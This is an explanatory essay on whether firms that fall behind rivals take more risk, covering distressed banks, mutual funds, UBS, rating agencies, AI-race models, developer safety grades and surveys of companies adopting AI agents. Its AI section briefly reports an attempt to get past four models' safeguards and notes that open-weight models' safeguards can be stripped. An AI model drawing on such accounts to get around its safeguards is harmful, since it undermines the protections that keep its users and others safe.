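A fairer test would compare each follower with Waymo at the same stage, for example over the first 10 million miles without a human in the car and on similar roads. A company that started later could buy better sensors and learn from Waymo's published mistakes, so if it still had more crashes than Waymo had at that stage, haste would be a more convincing explanation than inexperience.

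## Finance: troubled banks, trailing funds and rating agencies

Banks provide the best evidence on how firms behave near failure, because American banks file detailed accounts with regulators every quarter and many have failed. *How Important Is Moral Hazard For Distressed Banks?* (Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz, 2020) counts 1,351 failures in 1988–1990 and 362 in 2009–2011.

Bank owners also have more reason to gamble than most business owners. Banks borrow more than 90% of the money they use, compared with about half at the oil companies Gilje studied. They borrow much of this money from depositors, who have little reason to avoid a reckless bank because the government insures their savings. If nothing held the owners back, the banks closest to failure should take the most risk.

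### What a banking licence is worth

A bank's licence may discourage its owners from taking risks, because if the bank fails, they lose the future profits they could have earned from cheap deposits and loyal borrowers. Economists call the value of those profits the charter value or franchise value.

Suppose the indebted company from the earlier example is a bank with a licence worth 20. It has assets of 100 and debts of 95, and its owners could raise their expected stake from 5 to 10.5 by accepting a bad bet at even odds. Playing safe leaves them with 25, while gambling leaves them with 20.5 on average, because half the time they lose the licence too. If new competitors cut the licence's value to 8, playing safe is worth 13 and gambling 14.5. The owners prefer the gamble whenever the licence is worth less than 11.

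In 1990 Michael Keeley used this argument to explain why American banks took more risk as competition grew. *Bank Competition and Financial Stability* (Akins, Li and colleagues, 2016) reports that 1,143 banks failed between 1983 and 1990, compared with 228 from 1945 to 1982. Keeley inferred the strength of competition from banks' stock market valuations, which are a weak measure because they also reflect each bank's own risks.

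Later studies used better measures. Gan (2004), in *Banking market structure and financial stability*, examined Texas thrifts (savings institutions that mostly make home loans) during the 1980s property crash. Akins and colleagues report that Gan found competition made a thrift's franchise less valuable, which led it to take more risk. Jiang, Levine and Lin (2017), in *Does Competition Affect Bank Risk?*, isolated changes in competition that individual banks had not caused, and found that more competition substantially raised banks' risk and lowered their profits and charter values.

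Boyd and De Nicoló objected in 2005 that this argument leaves out the borrowers. A bank with few competitors charges more for loans, which makes its borrowers more likely to go bankrupt and pushes them towards riskier projects. Akins and colleagues found support for this view by comparing American states before and during the 2008 financial crisis. Banks facing less competition held riskier assets before the crisis and were more likely to fail or face action from regulators during it. They also rejected fewer mortgage applications. Banks in competitive states failed less often even though they had smaller capital cushions.

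*Competition and risk taking in banking* (Arping, 2019) models how thinner profit margins can make a bank more careful, because it has less room for error. Suppose a bank's risky loans lose 4 in a bad year and 5 in a terrible one, while its safe loans lose 2 and 4. A bank that can absorb losses of 6 survives either kind of year with risky loans, so it has no need to be careful. If competition cuts the losses it can absorb to 3, the bank switches to safe loans, but it now fails in a terrible year. Competition has made the bank more prudent but also more likely to fail, and in Arping's model the added prudence is never enough to offset the thinner margins.

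A rising failure rate is therefore poor evidence that banks are gambling, so researchers have to look at what banks do before they fail.

### What distressed banks do

Ben-David and colleagues examined nearly all American commercial banks in 1985–1994 and 2005–2014, two periods that each included a banking crisis. They had about 480,000 quarterly observations of 15,915 banks for the first period and 260,000 observations of 8,131 banks for the second.

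They counted a bank as distressed if it was in the lowest tenth of banks on two measures at once. The first was its equity ratio, which is the owners' investment as a share of the bank's assets. The second was its Z-score:

Z = (average return on assets + equity ratio) ÷ standard deviation of return on assets

The Z-score estimates how many unusually bad results in a row would wipe out the owners' investment. A bank has a Z-score of 10 if it breaks even on average, its equity ratio is 5%, and its return varies by 0.5 points from quarter to quarter. The cut-off for the lowest tenth was 17.8 in the first period and 31.0 in the second.

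About 4% of the observations in the first period and 3% in the second met both conditions. Distress raised a bank's chance of failing within three years by about 20 percentage points, compared with an average failure rate of about 2%.

The distressed banks shrank, whereas owners who wanted to gamble would keep borrowing and lending. The table shows how the distressed banks changed over the following year relative to other banks.

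| | 1985–1994 | 2009–2011 crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Total assets | −8.3% | −10.2% |
| Loans | −8.9% | −9.5% |
| Branches | −3.4% | −5.9% |
| Employees | −7.1% | −7.4% |

Distressed banks also cut dividends by 25.5% in the first period and 30.5% in the second, and many raised new money from their owners. In these data, they paid slightly lower interest rates than other banks, and their deposits fell by 9.3%. This does not fit the common story that failing banks in the 1980s offered high rates to attract deposits and then lent the money recklessly.

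As a result, their equity ratios rose by about 0.8 percentage points in a year relative to other banks. That is a large change for banks that were losing about 7% of their equity every quarter and whose ratios averaged 4.3% in the first period and 5.7% in the second. During the 2009–2011 crisis, the increase was only about 0.3 points, except at banks that received money from the government's rescue programme, where it stayed near 0.8.

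Measured risk fell too. The Z-score of distressed banks, which is higher when insolvency is less likely, more than doubled in the first period, and their earnings became steadier in both. The share of loans being repaid on time rose in the first period but not clearly in the second, when the banks moved towards assets that regulators classed as safer.

The Z-score result is the least convincing, because a bank selected for an unusually low score will tend to look better a year later even if its managers do nothing. Cuts to loans and dividends are better evidence because managers have to decide to make them. Ben-David and colleagues also compared the second-period changes in banks' accounts with each bank's own five-year average to allow for any natural rebound, and found even larger reductions in borrowing.

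### Supervisors, averages and hidden risks

Banks probably did not become careful only because of a law Congress passed in 1991, which required regulators to step in early when a bank's capital ran low. Banks were already rebuilding their equity before the law, and the results held when Ben-David and colleagues left out the banks that it restricted. Just after the law passed, distressed banks did rebuild their equity more than 50% faster than before, although this did not last into the second period. Supervisors could also put pressure on banks informally, and in both periods could order them to stop paying dividends, so the study cannot show what an unsupervised bank would do.

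An average can also hide a few banks that gamble. If 90 distressed banks cut their loans by 12% and 10 increased them by 20%, the average would be a fall of 8.8%, close to the figure in the table. Ben-David and colleagues accept that some distressed banks probably gamble. They cite a 2012 study by Koudstaal and van Wijnbergen, which found that listed American banks moved into riskier assets after their share prices slumped. A study of Italian banks whose profits had collapsed found that about a third recovered, and that those banks had cut lending to their riskiest borrowers. Caution may therefore help a troubled bank survive, which would help explain why most choose it.

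Some gamblers might also have failed within a year and dropped out of the data. Ben-David and colleagues checked this by measuring changes over one quarter instead of four, which gave similar results. They also followed the banks that later failed. Those banks also cut their assets and staff, and their equity ratios fell because they lost capital that they could not replace. In the first period, however, they paid higher deposit rates than the distressed banks that survived, as one would expect if some of them were gambling.

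The most serious objection is that a bank can hide risk. Ben-David and colleagues reply that the risk would have to escape several measures and go unnoticed by the bank's business partners. Events in 2022 make this reply less reassuring. Interest rates rose sharply that year, reducing the value of American banks' assets by $2.2 trillion. Banks can protect themselves with hedges, contracts that gain value when rates rise, but *Limited Hedging and Gambling for Resurrection by U.S. Banks* (Jiang, Matvos and colleagues, 2023) found that over three quarters of the banks it examined made no material use of the main kind. According to a summary from the Hoover Institution, the banks with the most fragile funding sold or reduced their hedges, which let them record a profit but exposed them to further rises.

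Selling a hedge at a profit increases a bank's reported equity. The measures in the study of distressed banks would therefore have shown such a bank becoming safer, even though the sale left it more exposed.

Accounting rules give banks another way to hide losses. If a bank classes bonds as ones it will hold until they are repaid, it does not have to record most falls in their market price. Chicago Booth's *US Banks' Big Interest Rate Gamble* reports that banks under federal regulators were less likely to reclassify bonds this way than banks under state regulators. *Monetary Tightening, Commercial Real Estate Distress, and US Bank Fragility* (Matvos, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) found that banks in greater danger of insolvency, and those under lenient state supervision, were particularly likely to conceal bad loans by extending them.

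A bank that hides a loss may be trying to buy time, not to take more risk. Theory also gives no clear prediction of how weak banks would have behaved in 2022. In a model by Varraso (2025), banks with little net worth take less interest-rate risk to preserve their franchise value, even though deposit insurance encourages gambling.

The evidence from banks mostly suggests that firms become more cautious close to failure, though this is disputed. It agrees with Gilje's finding that indebted oil companies drilled safer wells, and it covers far more firms. But it concerns the risks that appear in accounts, and banks have supervisors that most other firms lack.

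### Mutual funds that trail at mid-year

A mutual fund, which pools savers' money to buy shares, is in no danger of bankruptcy when it trails its rivals. Its managers still have a reason to gamble, because investors move their money into recent winners. From 1999 to 2022, the best-performing 5% of funds attracted enough new money in the following year to grow by nearly 12%, according to *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments* (Chen, Hughson and Stoughton, 2024). Finishing near the top brings a far greater reward than finishing in the middle.

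In 1996 Brown, Harlow and Starks found that funds trailing at mid-year took more risk in the second half than funds that were leading. They concluded that the trailing managers were trying to catch up. But in 2001 Busse used daily returns instead of monthly ones and found no such increase, and other researchers found the pattern in some years and its opposite in others.

Chen and colleagues argue that leaders, rather than trailing managers, change how much risk they take. In their model, several equally skilled managers compete for one prize, and all of them take as much risk as they can at the start. Halfway through, the leader may switch to playing safe, but only if the lead is big enough. Any lead is worth protecting against a single rival, but when there are many rivals, one of them will probably get lucky. If each rival has a 45% chance of overtaking a leader who plays safe, the leader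 beats one rival 55% of the time, but beats ten independent rivals less than 1% of the time. A leader with a small lead over many rivals therefore does better to keep taking risks.

The test used 58,419 yearly observations of funds and compared each fund with others of the same investment style. Volatility, a measure of how much a fund's returns swing, fell for most funds in the second half of the year. It fell by 1.98 percentage points for funds in the middle, 2.40 points for those in the top fifth at the end of June, and 2.32 points for those in the bottom fifth. The trailing funds therefore increased their risk slightly relative to the leaders, as in the 1996 study, but reduced it more than the funds in the middle did.

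Within the top fifth, each extra point of lead was associated with a further drop of about 0.6 points in volatility, which fits the model. But the trailing funds also cut risk more the further behind they were, whereas the model predicts that they would keep taking as much risk as they could. Chen and colleagues suggest that this is because managers with poor results fear losing their jobs.

Another possible explanation is that funds that take big risks early in the year, which are more likely to end up near the top or the bottom, simply return to normal volatility afterwards. Chen and colleagues respond that the size of the gap mattered much more for leaders than for trailing funds, which suggests that at least the leaders acted on purpose. Under either explanation, there is little sign that the trailing managers were gambling to catch up.

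### UBS and the gap in fixed income

UBS, the Swiss bank, was also far from failing when it made the investments that nearly ruined it. According to *Subprime Crisis* (2008), the Swiss Federal Banking Commission's public summary of its regulatory investigation, UBS had one of the most admired balance sheets in its peer group before the crisis and could borrow cheaply. Its investment bank had record results in 2006.

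But UBS had publicly set out to make its investment bank a market leader, and it concluded that it was losing ground to direct competitors, especially in fixed income, the business of trading bonds and other debt. The managers of that business planned to close the gap, partly by expanding in American mortgage securities.

UBS bundled mortgage-backed securities and divided the bundles into slices, called tranches, that would absorb losses in a fixed order. Investors wanted the riskier tranches because they paid well. The safest, known as super senior, paid so little that they were hard to sell, so UBS kept them. Since each earned little, the bank needed many to make the trade worthwhile. Some competitors began reducing their exposure to American housing in the third quarter of 2006, but UBS went on adding super senior tranches in the first half of 2007, until it held about $50 billion of them.

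They caused $21.7 billion of the $42.8 billion that UBS had written off by mid-2008, far more than most of its competitors lost.

The Commission says the pressure to catch up created a climate that led to several of UBS's mistakes. It found no evidence that managers knowingly took huge risks for bonuses, or that risk controllers deliberately ignored the risks. The bank's leaders were cautious about risks they recognised, and repeatedly turned down requests to lend more to heavily indebted companies. Managers who needed growth but could not take obvious risks put the bank's money into super senior tranches, which looked safe because they had the highest possible credit rating, AAA, and barely registered in UBS's risk reports.

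This makes UBS a poor example of a deliberate gamble. It is closer to the overloaded car factories, where ambition caused harm that nobody had chosen. Catching up cannot be the whole explanation, since the Commission notes that Merrill Lynch and Citigroup kept similar tranches and that nearly every bank misjudged the same risks. The report is also limited as evidence, because the Commission relied partly on the bank's own inquiry and had supervised UBS while the positions grew.

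### Rating agencies and a new rival

UBS trusted the AAA label because rating agencies exist to judge such risks. An agency grades how likely a borrower is to repay, from AAA at the top to D for default. The company that issues a bond usually pays for its rating, so an agency can please its customers by rating generously. The main check on this is the agency's reputation, since investors will stop relying on an agency whose highly rated bonds keep defaulting.

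Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) dominated credit rating for decades. Then a third agency, Fitch, grew quickly through mergers and expansion. In the median industry, its share of corporate bond ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007. Fitch grew much faster in some industries than in others, so Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, could compare what Moody's and S&P did where Fitch was strong and where it was weak.

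Ratings from the two established agencies rose with Fitch's share. When that share was 14 percentage points higher (one standard deviation), about one company in five had a rating one step higher, or one in nine when Becker and Milbourn compared each company only with itself over time. The ratings also predicted default less well. Companies that S&P rated as speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated as investment grade where Fitch had a small share, but 2.2 times as likely where Fitch had a large share.

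Default was no harder to predict from companies' accounts in the industries where Fitch grew fastest. This makes it less likely that Fitch grew fastest where companies were hard to judge, which would have made all ratings less accurate there. As a further check on cause and effect, Becker and Milbourn predicted each industry's later Fitch share from its 1995 share alone, so that events in the 2000s could not affect the prediction.

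Their preferred explanation resembles the argument about banking licences. An agency that refuses to inflate a customer's rating gives up income now to protect its future business. Protecting that business is worth less if a new rival will take part of it anyway.

Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) dispute the basic finding. In *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, they found no link between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings after controlling for unobserved differences between industries. Becker and Milbourn had already controlled for differences that stay constant, but not for every way industries might change over time. It is therefore uncertain whether competition inflated ratings.

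Even if Becker and Milbourn are right, their result is about rivalry rather than falling behind, because the firms whose standards slipped were the leaders, Moody's and S&P. Neither was struggling much, and Moody's revenue grew from $457 million to $2.26 billion between 1997 and 2007. Fitch, the smallest of the three, was slightly more generous, and a side test found that it rated the same bonds 0.2 steps higher than the other two did, but it was gaining ground. The result supports the view that competition can lower quality across a whole market, as it seems to have done among generic drug makers.

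S&P, one of the leading rating agencies, later did fall behind in one market. In July 2011 it found inconsistencies in its method for rating certain bonds backed by commercial property loans, and it withdrew its preliminary ratings from a deal that was about to close. The deal collapsed. Issuers then stopped hiring S&P for that type of bond for more than a year, although its business elsewhere remained large and healthy.

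*Reputation and Competition in the Credit Ratings Market* (Baghai and Becker, 2016) compared the ratings that S&P, Moody's and Fitch gave to the same tranches before and after an incident that led S&P to lose customers. S&P had not been more generous before the incident, but afterwards its ratings were on average 0.1 to 0.3 steps higher than the other two agencies', equivalent to raising one to three ratings in every ten by a single step. The gap was larger for big deals and important issuers, and it did not appear in other commercial mortgage bonds, where S&P had kept its customers. The published version, *Reputations and credit ratings* (Baghai and Becker, 2020), adds that S&P partly recovered its business as it eased its standards.

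Issuers hear privately how each agency would rate a deal before choosing which to hire, so the gap may partly reflect issuers hiring S&P only when it was generous. But S&P had also changed its rating criteria. According to NYU Law's summary of the case, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) accused S&P of misconduct over the criteria it published in 2012 to get back into the market. S&P agreed to pay more than $58 million to settle the federal charges (SEC, 2015) and another $19 million to settle with New York and Massachusetts.

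## AI developers: do those behind cut safety?

In theory, trailing firms have the most reason to cut corners in races like the one to build the most capable AI models, because safety testing delays a release and being first may be worth a great deal. In most theoretical models of this race, however, the trailing firm is not the one that causes a disaster.

### A race that skimping can win

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions lower its score, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the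 level of enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team does not care which team succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is 0.2 ahead, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, the follower can overtake it by choosing a level just under 0.4, which gives the follower an expected value of about 0.4. Letting the leader win is worth only 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so the follower overtakes. The leader therefore cuts its own safety to 0.4. To win now, the follower would have to go below 0.2, and it can get 0.2 by letting the leader win. In general, the leader's safety level is

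s = gap ÷ e

up to a maximum of 1. The leader always wins, so any disaster comes from the leader's AI. A follower makes the race dangerous simply by being close.

Adding teams tends to narrow the gap between the top two. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and enmity is 1, the chance of disaster is two thirds with two teams and five sixths with five.

When each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams skimp more on safety than stronger ones. With two teams and full enmity, a team with a capability of 0.4 chooses a safety level of 0.2, while one with a capability of 1.6 chooses 0.8. But a weak team wins only if its rival is weaker still, so its low safety level often makes no difference.

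That conclusion depends on the assumption that only the winner's AI can do harm. Several developers now sell models at the same time, so a trailing developer with poor safeguards can hurt people without taking the lead.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft about rival states, comes closer to the claim that followers cut safety. In its model, a country that is behind deploys a risky technology early if it is close enough to have a chance of winning and hostile enough to want to stop its rival from winning. A country that is far behind or only moderately hostile waits. Risk-taking therefore peaks when the follower is moderately far behind, as it did among the weightlifters.

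### What the 2026 models add

Armstrong and colleagues let each team choose its safety level only once. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) lets two firms change their speed of development at any time, while safety research advances at a fixed pace slower than the firms' top speed. A disaster that ends both firms' profits can strike at any moment, but only while the more capable firm is beyond what safety research can handle.

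Two patterns of behaviour can last. Either both firms race at top speed, or the leader holds back at some point while its rival catches up, and the two then advance in step with safety research. The follower races in both patterns, but its speed does no harm while it is behind, because in this model only the most capable AI creates risk.

Which pattern lasts depends on how dangerous it is to outrun safety research. Let h summarise the rate of disaster when both firms race, and let g be the speed of safety research, with top speed equal to 1. A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers that profit at rate β.

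- If h is below (1 − g)(α − β), only racing lasts. This threshold is the extra growth in profit that both firms get from racing together instead of pacing together.
- If h is above (1 − g)α, racing no longer lasts. This threshold is the extra growth that one firm gets from racing against a rival that races regardless.
- Between the two, either pattern can last, depending on what each firm expects of the other.

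With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1. In Fudenberg and Koh's example with h = 0.9, a leader earns 0.3396 per unit of its starting profit if it slows down and the follower keeps racing, compared with 0.3448 if it races from the start. It therefore slows down only if it expects the follower to stop racing after catching up.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. As the number of firms grows, the industry shifts resources towards speed. Beyond a certain number, firms race even though they expect winning to leave them worse off. Dziuda told UChicago News, in *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it might as well try to win. In the model, giving every firm more money always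 speeds up the race, but it can also make firms safer when there are few of them.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much of the speed of AI development comes from rivalry. In the model, three identical developers choose how much of their computing power to spend on making their AI more capable. A catastrophe at any of them ruins all three, but each gains by arriving first. In the main scenario, they finish a critical stage of development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A rule binding all three would lengthen the stage to 69 months and cut the chance to 4.1%. Competition for first place accounts for about 65% of the difference in risk, and the rest comes from each firm ignoring the danger it creates for the others. If the model instead starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe, competition's share falls to 44%.

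Those figures come from a hypothetical scenario, so they are an illustration of the argument, not a forecast. Because the three developers are identical, the model also cannot show whether a follower behaves worse than a leader. It suggests that one developer holding back alone achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow down only partly in response.

Models of AI races differ on whether secrecy makes them more dangerous. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, knowing how close a rival is adds to the danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's, hidden progress makes restraint harder, since a firm can build up a lead before its rival notices. In Gan's, there would be no race to win if developers published every finding immediately. The difference arises mostly because teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose only once, so they can't use what they learn to punish a rival for speeding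 up. Real developers release new AI systems every few months, which makes the two later models more realistic on this point.

### An experiment with 338 players

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, tests how people behave in a simulated AI race. The researchers recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338. Each participant played a company racing against one rival. In every round, each player chose either a safe move, which took them forward 1 step, or an unsafe move, which took them forward 1.5. The unsafe move also earned more points immediately, for example 2.4 instead of 1 if the rival played safe. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points.

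A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of the player's moves that were unsafe, multiplied by a cap of 10%, 60% or 90%. With a cap of 60%, a player who had made unsafe moves in half the rounds faced a 30% chance of a setback.

The researchers preregistered their main predictions, recording them before they collected the data. They expected fewer unsafe moves under the 90% cap than under the 60% cap, but the two groups behaved almost identically. They also expected people's general appetite for risk, measured beforehand with a choice between gambles, to predict unsafe moves, but it did not. The 10% group, which they added later, did play unsafe more often, by about a third of a standard deviation.

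The finding in the title comes from an analysis the researchers had not planned in advance. They estimated how the odds of an unsafe move changed with a player's position, using 2,888 choices from the second round onwards. The effect of position was statistically significant in only one of the four versions that included it, which also accounted for each player's first move. In that version the effect was only just significant (p = 0.048) and applied only when both players had just played safe. Adding up that version's estimates gives a different result after other moves.

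| Moves in the previous round | Change in the odds of an unsafe move for each step ahead |
|---|---|
| Both safe | −26% |
| Player safe, rival unsafe | −8% |
| Player unsafe, rival safe | +19% |
| Both unsafe | +23% |

After two unsafe moves, the player in front was more likely than the player behind to play unsafe again, although the last three figures are too uncertain to rely on individually.

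A rival's last move mattered more than the player's position. When a player had just played safe, a rival's unsafe move raised the player's odds of switching to unsafe by about 84%. This effect was significant in all four versions that included it. It was weaker in the preregistered type of analysis, where the effects of both the rival's move and the player's position fell just short of significance.

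The design also makes a player's position hard to interpret. Both players have the same number of rounds, so a player can only get ahead by making more unsafe moves. The player who is behind has therefore always played safer so far, and winners' higher rate of unsafe moves follows from the rules of the game. The researchers could have isolated the effect of falling behind by giving one randomly chosen player in each pair a head start.

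The rules also gave losing players a reason to be reckless, because a setback could hit only a player who won or tied. A player who was certain to lose could collect the higher payment for unsafe moves at no risk. A real developer in last place can still be sued for harm its model causes. That position had such a fragile effect even under these rules counts against the title, and the data would better support a title about copying a reckless rival. (The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, funded one of the two researchers.)

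### The leading three and the rest

In November 2026 Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests AI models, ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second and Google's Gemini 4 Neon third. These three leading companies also had the best safety grades in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). For the index, seven experts graded nine developers on evidence collected up to 3 June 2026, with overall scores on a scale of 0 to 4.3.

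| Developer | Grade, December 2025 | Grade, July 2026 | Score, July 2026 | Risk assessment, July 2026 | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | C+ | Yes |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | D | D− | 0.88 | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | 0.87 | F | No |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | D− | No |
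| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F | No |
| Mistral | not graded | F | 0.33 | F | No |

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) found a clear divide on safety between the top three companies and the rest. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published safety frameworks, which set out the dangers a company will test for and what it will do if it finds them, but Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral have not. The index's panel found large gaps in xAI's testing and no procedure linking dangerous results to decisions about release.

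These grades mostly measure what developers disclose. The institute relied on public documents and a voluntary survey, and had to assume that companies' statements were true. A developer that tested thoroughly but published nothing would get a poor grade. Answering the survey is one of the 37 things the panel considered. So the grades are better evidence that trailing developers disclose less than that their models are more dangerous.

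Tests of the models themselves avoid this problem, but they separate leaders from followers less clearly. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes an attempt to get past the safeguards of four major models. The safeguards of Anthropic and OpenAI held, while those of xAI, a follower, and Google, one of the three leaders, did not.

It also matters whether a model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run it, and so remove its safeguards. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reports that such models did worst in a comparison of how AI behaves when it acts on its own. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes an index of how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. Its testers run open-weight models without the separate filters that a company can place around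 a model on its own servers, because a determined attacker would do the same.

Several trailing developers, including DeepSeek, release their models this way. A company that can't sell the best model can win users by giving away a good one, much as a follower in Cabral's model picks a path the leader has not taken. If that is why they do it, being behind leads to releases that are harder to make safe, even if the developer doesn't cut any safety work.

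### Rank at the time of release

A developer's rank can change within weeks, while safety grades come out twice a year. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report. Artificial Analysis ranked the model first at the time, so xAI was ahead when it departed most visibly from its rivals' practice. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said the company had tested for dangerous capabilities, and it published a report the following month. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro also topped a public ranking on its release in March 2025. Google published the model's safety documentation about three weeks later and said the first version had been experimental.

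There is little evidence on testing time, because developers do not publish comparable figures. The best-known report concerns OpenAI, a leading developer. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time it gave staff and outside groups to test new models from months to days. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient. That may be true, and shorter tests are not necessarily worse. But Armstrong and colleagues would also expect a leader to cut safety when rivals are close behind.

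Comparing the same company over time is more informative than comparing xAI with Anthropic, which differ in much besides their rank. xAI went from first place in July 2025 to outside the top three in November 2026, and its grade fell from D to F between the two editions of the index. That fits the idea that falling behind weakens safety. But Meta, which was also outside the top three, improved over the same period, so these two cases don't settle the question.

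### Money and scrutiny

Leaders tend to have more money, which could explain their better safety work even if rank has no effect. Airlines and factories became more dangerous when cash ran short, and a developer that can't afford enough computing power may skimp on tests. Yet several of the weak performers on safety have rich owners. Meta and Alibaba are among the world's largest technology companies, and xAI belongs to SpaceX. Lack of money is a more plausible explanation for a smaller company such as Mistral.

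Governments also watch the leaders more closely. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 within days of its release, citing national security, according to the Future of Life Institute. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 only to trusted partners, at the government's request, so that officials could assess it. So some of the leaders' caution is not voluntary. Officials have less reason to hold back a weaker model, just as aviation regulators may watch small airlines less closely than large ones.

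This difference may be shrinking within the United States. On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed a White House accord on safety controls and audits, as Gan describes. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the White House has given developers of the most advanced models until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. The accord has no penalties and sets no limit on speed, and neither Mistral nor any Chinese developer signed it.

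### When a rival's release loosens the rules

A careless follower can also lower the leaders' standards. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its main safety policy, lets the company relax its safeguards if a rival releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable protection. To do so, OpenAI must confirm that the rival has released such a model, announce the change publicly, judge that the change will not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

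Such a clause assumes that a safeguard does little once people can get the same help elsewhere. Suppose 1,000 people want to use a model to plan an attack, and 950 of them could easily switch to a rival's unprotected model. OpenAI's safeguards would then stop only 50, while still inconveniencing its honest customers. But every developer can reason the same way, so one careless release could justify weaker safeguards at one company after another. The promise to keep safeguards stronger than the rival's would limit this, but not by much if the rival has none.

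The leading developers have gone further than this one clause. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models approached a dangerous threshold, and that some had made the promise conditional on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have replaced it with a lasting one.

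Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, defended its change to TIME in February 2026, saying it would help nobody if Anthropic stopped training models while competitors pressed ahead. Gan's result that one developer's restraint has limited value gives that argument some support. But the companies that loosened their promises include all three leaders, so these changes are poor evidence that being behind makes firms less careful. The pattern looks more like the one in the credit rating industry, where Moody's and S&P may have lowered their standards as Fitch gained ground.

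According to Fudenberg and Koh, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development in September 2026, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI soon backed the idea. Under earlier offers, as the Future of Life Institute describes them, a pause would begin only if several well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped together on terms they could verify.

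At least one leading developer seems to have halted work on a model without waiting for its rivals to do the same. FORSMILE's *今週のAIニュース9選* (2026), a Japanese news digest, reports that OpenAI disclosed on 30 November that it had halted training and evaluation of its most capable model in September. One halt is weak evidence, but it is closer to the behavior of Fudenberg and Koh's patient leader than to that of the leader in the 2013 model, who cuts safety to stay ahead.

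## Companies adopting AI agents under competitive pressure

Companies that buy AI also have to choose between speed and testing. AI agents carry out multi-step tasks by taking actions such as sending messages, changing records or running code, so their mistakes can reach customers before anyone at the company notices. An insurer that lets an agent settle claims this month starts saving money sooner than one that first spends half a year checking the agent's decisions. If falling behind makes firms careless, we would expect trailing companies to deploy agents with less testing than leaders do.

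### How many companies run agents

Official statistics mostly count AI of any kind rather than agents specifically. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, found that 18% of American businesses used AI around the start of 2026, or 32% when weighted by number of employees. More than half of the businesses using AI applied it in three or fewer business functions. The unweighted share was still about 18% in April 2026, and businesses' plans pointed to about 22% by the autumn. Comparisons with earlier years are unreliable because, as the Federal Reserve (2026) notes, the Census Bureau changed its question in November 2025 from AI used in producing goods or services to AI used in any business function.

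Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) found that the share of British businesses with at least ten employees using AI rose from about 12% in September 2023 to 35% in June 2026. The ONS also cites a survey in which executives at 78% of American firms reported using AI. Each executive answers for the whole firm, so a firm can count as using AI even if only one department uses a chatbot.

About 1% of British businesses used AI agents in spring 2025, according to DSIT's *AI Adoption Research*, a government survey of 3,500 businesses. It found that 16% used AI and 7% of those used agents.

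Newer figures come mainly from firms that sell advice on technology. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) reports a survey by McKinsey. KPMG (2026), the accounting firm Grant Thornton (*Technology industry*, 2026) and the research firm Forrester (*The State Of Agentic AI In 2026*, 2026) have published others.

| Survey | Who answered | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
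| Tinkoff and colleagues | Organisations with revenue above $1 billion | Scaling agents | 40% |
| Tinkoff and colleagues | Smaller organisations | Scaling agents | 22% |
| Grant Thornton | Firms in all industries | Scaling or fully integrating agents | 38% |
| Grant Thornton | Technology firms | Scaling or fully integrating agents | 81% |
| KPMG | American organisations | Building, testing or deploying agents | 62% |
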